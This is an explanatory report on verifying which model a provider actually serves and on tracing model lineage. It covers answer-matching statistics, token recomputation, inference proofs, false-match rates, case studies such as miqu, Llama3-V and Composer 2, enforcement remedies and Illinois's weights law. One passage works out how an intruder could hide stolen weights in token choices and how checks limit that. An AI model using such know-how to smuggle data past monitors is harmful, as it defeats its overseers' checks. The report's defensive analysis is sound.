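difference = similarity within group 1 + similarity within group 2 − 2 × similarity between groups

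Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and similarity means the chance that two answers match. If the published model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the API 60%, the difference is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.02. The customer can shuffle the answers between the groups to see whether chance could explain that difference.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues used a simple comparison of text strings. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various changes to a model. In summer 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave different answers from Meta's published weights. The differences could be due to software bugs or different default settings rather than cheating.

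The test is much weaker against a host that cheats only some of the time. If the host sends a tenth of requests to another model, every difference in answer frequencies shrinks to a tenth. The measure above depends on the squares of those differences, so it shrinks to a hundredth. In a later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text performed poorly at detecting occasional substitution and quantised models.

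### Recomputing answers despite numerical noise

A verifier who has the weights can check individual answers. The host records the prompt, the answer and the random seed it used to choose each token. The verifier runs the same model on a sample of these records and checks whether the model chooses the same tokens. Checking an answer this way is faster than generating it, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once. TOPLOC and DiFR, both from 2025, work in roughly this way, although TOPLOC compares internal values instead of tokens.

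Even without tampering, two machines can get different results from the same computation, because computers round after each addition and different machines add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Such differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks.

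This noise determines how reliable the check can be. Suppose machines running the original model disagree with each other on 1% of tokens, and a quantised model disagrees with the original on 4%. A verifier checks 300 tokens and raises an alarm if it finds nine or more mismatches.

| Honest mismatch rate | Honest hosts wrongly flagged | Quantised models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 2% | 15% | 15% |

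These figures assume that mismatches are independent. Doubling the noise raises the false positive rate about 40-fold, because nine mismatches are then only slightly more than an honest host typically produces. Checking 3,000 tokens would make both kinds of error negligible at the 1% noise level. Using the same hardware and software as the host should also help by reducing the noise.

Recomputation can also limit the theft of model weights through a server's answers. An intruder who controls the server but can send out only ordinary answers could hide the weights in the choice of words. If each token carries one hidden bit, sending out a 16 GB model takes 128 billion tokens. Suppose instead that the sampling seed allows only one correct token at 99% of positions, and numerical noise makes two acceptable at the rest. An intruder who wants to pass every check can then hide at most 0.01 bits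 per token on average, and needs at least 12.8 trillion tokens. The intruder must not be able to choose the seed, which could also carry hidden information. Checking tokens also doesn't stop an intruder from hiding information in the timing of answers.

### Proving what a closed model ran

Customers of a closed model can't recompute its answers, because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes that the provider publish a commitment to all of these and attach a proof to each answer. Earlier proof systems check a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which can give different answers from the floating-point model that customers use. They are also slow; one of them, FlashProve, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary serving system needs to read the prompt.

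Song's system instead proves randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation. It checks each piece using that piece's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per million blocks, and each proof checks many blocks, so the tests alone can't confirm Song's target of at most about one failure per million answers.

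Random checking also leaves room for partial cheating. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song wants the chance to be that small because a dishonest provider could retry a proof an enormous number of times. However, the default settings give no such assurance of catching a provider who skips slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Proving is already slow, and a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

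### Cost, trust and leaked weights

The table compares the main options. "Trust" here means whom the person relying on the check has to believe.

| Method | Main cost | Trust | Use after the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying training | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments | A verifier who sees the data and weights | Evidence of who trained the model |
| Proving adapter training | About 1,000 times each step | The proof system and its software | Evidence of how the owner made the adapter |
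| Encrypted storage | Specialised hardware and a key service | The chip maker, the custodian and the approved software | None for the leaked copy |
| Recomputing answers | An extra pass for each sampled answer | A verifier who has the weights and prompts | None if the thief runs the model privately |
| Proving answers | Many times the cost of serving | The proof system and its software | None, since a thief can prove answers from stolen weights |

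For most organisations, secure hardware is probably the only one of these methods that adds little enough computation to use on every answer and also keeps the weights secret. Xia and colleagues describe it as fast but dependent on the hardware vendor. Recomputation suits a laboratory that licenses B to a hosting company, because the laboratory already has the weights and can check as many answers as its computing capacity allows. Cryptographic proofs make more sense when the two sides don't trust each other or any chip maker, and only a few answers matter enough to justify the extra computation.

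Revoking the key has no effect on an unencrypted copy of the weights. A thief can run that copy on ordinary hardware and refuse every check. A training log with a trustworthy date could still help the owner in a dispute, because a thief who took only the final weights wouldn't have the original checkpoints. To find the copy, the owner would still have to compare weights or test answers.

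## Acting on a provenance match: evidence, error rates and enforcement

Suppose the laboratory tests Q and finds that it matches B. If the test is right, the two models are related, but that isn't enough for a case against the hosting company, because most tests can't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. The laboratory also needs dated evidence, such as an entry for B in a public signing log from before Q existed.

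B's licence allows derivatives that give credit, so even if Q descends from B, the hosting company has broken the terms only if it left the credit out. Proving a breach doesn't settle the remedy, because the hobbyist dropped the credit from M's model card. The laboratory has to decide whom to pursue, in which country and for what. If the only harm is a missing credit, the realistic outcome may be that the company adds it.

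### Why most matches from a hub-wide search are wrong

Suppose 200 of the 2 million models on Hugging Face descend from B. The laboratory runs a test on all 2 million that detects 95% of true descendants and wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated models:

true matches = 0.95 × 200 = 190

false matches = 0.001 × 1,999,800 ≈ 2,000

share of matches that are right = 190 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 9%

The test is reasonably good, since a match multiplies the odds of descent by 950 (0.95 ÷ 0.001), but unrelated models outnumber descendants by about 10,000 to 1. If the laboratory had good reason to suspect Q and put the chance of descent at 1 in 10 before testing, the same match would raise that chance to 99%.

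| False positive rate | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 0.02 | 99.99% |

At a false-match rate of 10⁻⁸ per comparison, the laboratory could run about 50 searches like this one before expecting a false match. That rate would still be too high if Hugging Face compared every model with every other, because about 2 trillion comparisons would produce about 20,000 false matches.

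Nobody can realistically confirm a false-match rate of 10⁻⁸ by testing models known to be unrelated. Even if the test made no mistakes, it would take about 300 million independent comparisons to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit apparently made one false match among 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of 1.8%. At that rate, there would be about 36,000 false matches across the hub. The true rate on ordinary models is probably lower, because Cisco chose many of the pairs to be difficult.

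A rate as low as 10⁻⁸ must therefore come from a calculation based on something random, such as a model's starting weights or the shuffled order of its training data. That calculation relies on assumptions that may fail, perhaps because two developers used the same random seed or a bug affects one file format. If they fail for one unrelated model in 100,000, the laboratory would get about 20 false matches rather than the calculated 0.02.

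A test with a very low error rate can also match B to models that only share an ancestor with it. If the laboratory had started B from a Qwen model, other Qwen derivatives could match B. Those matches would correctly show that the models are related, but none of the derivatives would be a copy of B.

A more practical approach is to follow up each match with a second test. If this test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 180 descendants and two unrelated models would remain. But if 200 of the original false matches were models trained on the same text as B, and both tests wrongly matched them for that reason, slightly more than half of the remaining matches would be wrong. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For example, if the first test compared the models' answers, the second could compare their weights.

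### The miqu leak

On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users suspected it belonged to the French company Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format, performed unusually well, and had a name that could stand for "Mistral quantized". None of this was strong evidence, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name.

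Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question by announcing that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He described it as a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. It isn't clear whether the watermark helped identify the customer.

The weight comparison by Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the link to Llama 2. But many other models descend from Llama 2, so the comparison couldn't have shown that this one was Mistral's. An outsider would have needed Mistral's own copy to show that. Mistral could presumably have demanded a takedown, but Mensch instead commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". The page was still online when VentureBeat published its article.

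### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Technical evidence played a much larger part in the Llama3-V case. In 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, the Hugging Face user pzc163 accused them of copying a model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*. The user cited an identical structure, code that differed mainly in variable names, and a tokenizer with the same added tokens. The user also said the Llama3-V team had deleted a complaint about this from its GitHub page.

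The MiniCPM team then found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed to match. The most convincing test used an ancient Chinese script found on bamboo strips, which the team had trained MiniCPM to read using its own unreleased scans. On 1,000 images of the script, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers 87% of the time. No other pair of models the team compared gave any identical answers.

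Llama3-V got 236 of the images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. Both models were right on 752 images, so to reach 87% agreement they must have given the same wrong answer on about 118 others. Two independent models might find the same images difficult, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong answer that often in a script with so many characters. The secret scans also helped show the direction of copying, because the Llama3-V team had no obvious way to train on them.

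According to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, the two students apologised on the Monday after the model's release and said they had taken it down. They admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, but not that they had copied the weights. The test made an innocent explanation very hard to believe, but they probably responded so quickly because of public pressure.

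### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn discovered the connection within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model.

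The identifier alone did not prove the connection, because Cursor could have had another reason for using it. But Fynn's post received 2.6 million views, and a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection the same day. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Without the identifier, outsiders would have had to rely on testing Composer's answers, because they had no weights to compare. Those tests might have been inconclusive, because Robinson estimated that Cursor's own training accounted for three quarters of the total computation.

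It is much less clear whether Cursor broke a licence. Moonshot AI's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. VentureBeat describes K2.5's licence as another modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and suggests that Cursor may not have met its attribution terms. But eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot called the use authorised, under a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. That partnership may have had different terms from the public licence. Moonshot publicly supported Cursor instead of complaining.

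The terms can also depend on the exact model version. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot introduced the attribution clause with K2 in July 2025, then wrote a new licence for K3. Someone who knows only that a product uses "Kimi" can't tell which terms apply.

In all three cases, the argument about the facts largely ended when someone with inside knowledge admitted at least part of the connection. When Huawei denied copying Qwen for its Pangu model, a published similarity score didn't settle the matter. These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because people recognised the copies quickly, whereas someone who disguises the weights and says nothing may never be caught.

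### What an owner can do

The available actions require different kinds of proof, and a lineage test supplies only part of it.

| Action | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown by a model hub | A complaint that satisfies the hub's rules | Earlier downloads remain in use |
| Account ban | A breach of the provider's terms | The user can open new accounts or use a reseller |
| Licence claim | The licence that applied and the term the user broke | A company several steps down the chain may never have agreed to it |
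| Trade-secret suit | Proof that the weights were secret and that someone obtained or used them improperly | It can't protect weights the owner has published |
| Copyright suit | Proof that copyright covers the weights and that the defendant copied them | US law requires a human author, and training sets the weights automatically |
| Export controls or sanctions | A government decision | They restrict a company but don't remove its copy |

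A takedown is usually the quickest enforcement option, but it can also remove evidence. After Llama3-V disappeared from Hugging Face, the MiniCPM team uploaded its own copy of the weights so others could check the results. An owner should save the suspect files, their hashes and the model card before complaining. US copyright law generally protects a website from liability if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. This gives model hubs a reason to remove a model first and examine the evidence later, which is a serious problem when most matches from a broad search are wrong.

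The miqu leak would probably have suited a trade-secret claim, because Mistral had shared the model with only a few customers. Such a claim is harder to make against distillation, since the provider sells its model's answers to the public. The provider would probably need to rely on how the distiller obtained access, for example by using false identities.

Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. If a regulator issued a similar order about B, someone would need a complete lineage chain to find F, G, M and Q.

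Export controls have had a mixed record. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Also in January, it restricted exports of American technology to Zhipu. If Anthropic's later account is correct, Zhipu was still extracting reasoning from Claude 17 months after that restriction. The September 2026 joint advisory on distillation recommended precautions but imposed no penalties on the companies it named.

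### Illinois's law on model weights

Some US states have begun to regulate how developers protect their weights. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that the core requirements are substantially the same in all three states.

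The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

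As of December 2026, the Illinois Act's duty to protect weights is still more than a year from taking effect. Nee's article implies that it begins on 1 January 2027, but under the Act that date is when a different duty begins, an annual filing that identifies the developer and its owners.

The Act's requirements are also fairly limited. It doesn't set a minimum standard of security, so each developer in effect writes its own. Failing to follow that standard can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the Act's provision on theft covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft without such harm would probably not have to report it.

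Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so the owner of stolen weights gets no new claim, although existing claims remain available. The Act also doesn't require developers to name a base model. Its transparency reports cover matters such as release dates, languages and intended uses, so they wouldn't have revealed the link between Composer 2 and Kimi.

### Who should run the test

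Anyone can compare two models whose weights are public, for example with Cisco's kit, which runs on an ordinary processor. If only B's weights are public, anyone can compare its answers with Q's, but only the laboratory has the training record needed for the order test. If both models are closed, neither side can compare the weights without the other's cooperation.

Both sides have good reasons to refuse. The laboratory would be giving its most valuable files to a competitor, and its training record could expose it to copyright claims. A hosting company has more reason to refuse if it is guilty, but an innocent one would also risk a leak, and the test might reveal a parent model that it has no duty to disclose.

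A neutral examiner could reduce these risks by receiving both sets of weights in confidence and reporting only the result. The two sides should agree beforehand on the test, the threshold for a match and a set of unrelated control models. This would stop either side from choosing a favourable method later, and the controls would help expose false ownership claims. The examiner would also need to check that the hosting company had submitted the model it actually serves, since the company could hand over a different model to avoid a match. One way to check is to compare the submitted model's answers with those from the API.

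The conditions for audits in Illinois could be adapted for lineage disputes, although those audits check whether a developer follows its safety rules, not where its models came from. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents, but developers can require them to work on site, keep the material confidential and limit their notes. Auditors and developers can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The selection process seems to need changing, because under the Act the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In a dispute, both sides should agree on the examiner, or a court should appoint one.

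### The burden on small and open developers

Lineage enforcement could easily fall hardest on people who publish their model weights, because anyone can test those models, while a company with a closed model can refuse. All 2,000 false matches in the earlier search would implicate people who had published their models, many of them hobbyists who can't afford a lawyer.

Detailed record-keeping duties could have a similar effect. A large company can hire staff to document datasets and arrange audits, but a hobbyist who merges two models in an evening might stop publishing or upload the result anonymously, which would make lineage records worse.

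Illinois avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to very large developers, and Moonshot's attribution clause likewise covers only very large products. But such thresholds exclude many of the places where records are lost. In the running example, B's credit disappeared when the hobbyist uploaded M, and neither rule would cover the hobbyist.

A light duty would probably work better, with everyone required to name the parent model if they know it and to pass on its licence notice. Merging and fine-tuning software could fill in most of this automatically. Hubs could give uploaders a chance to explain a match before removing their models, except where a model poses an immediate security risk.
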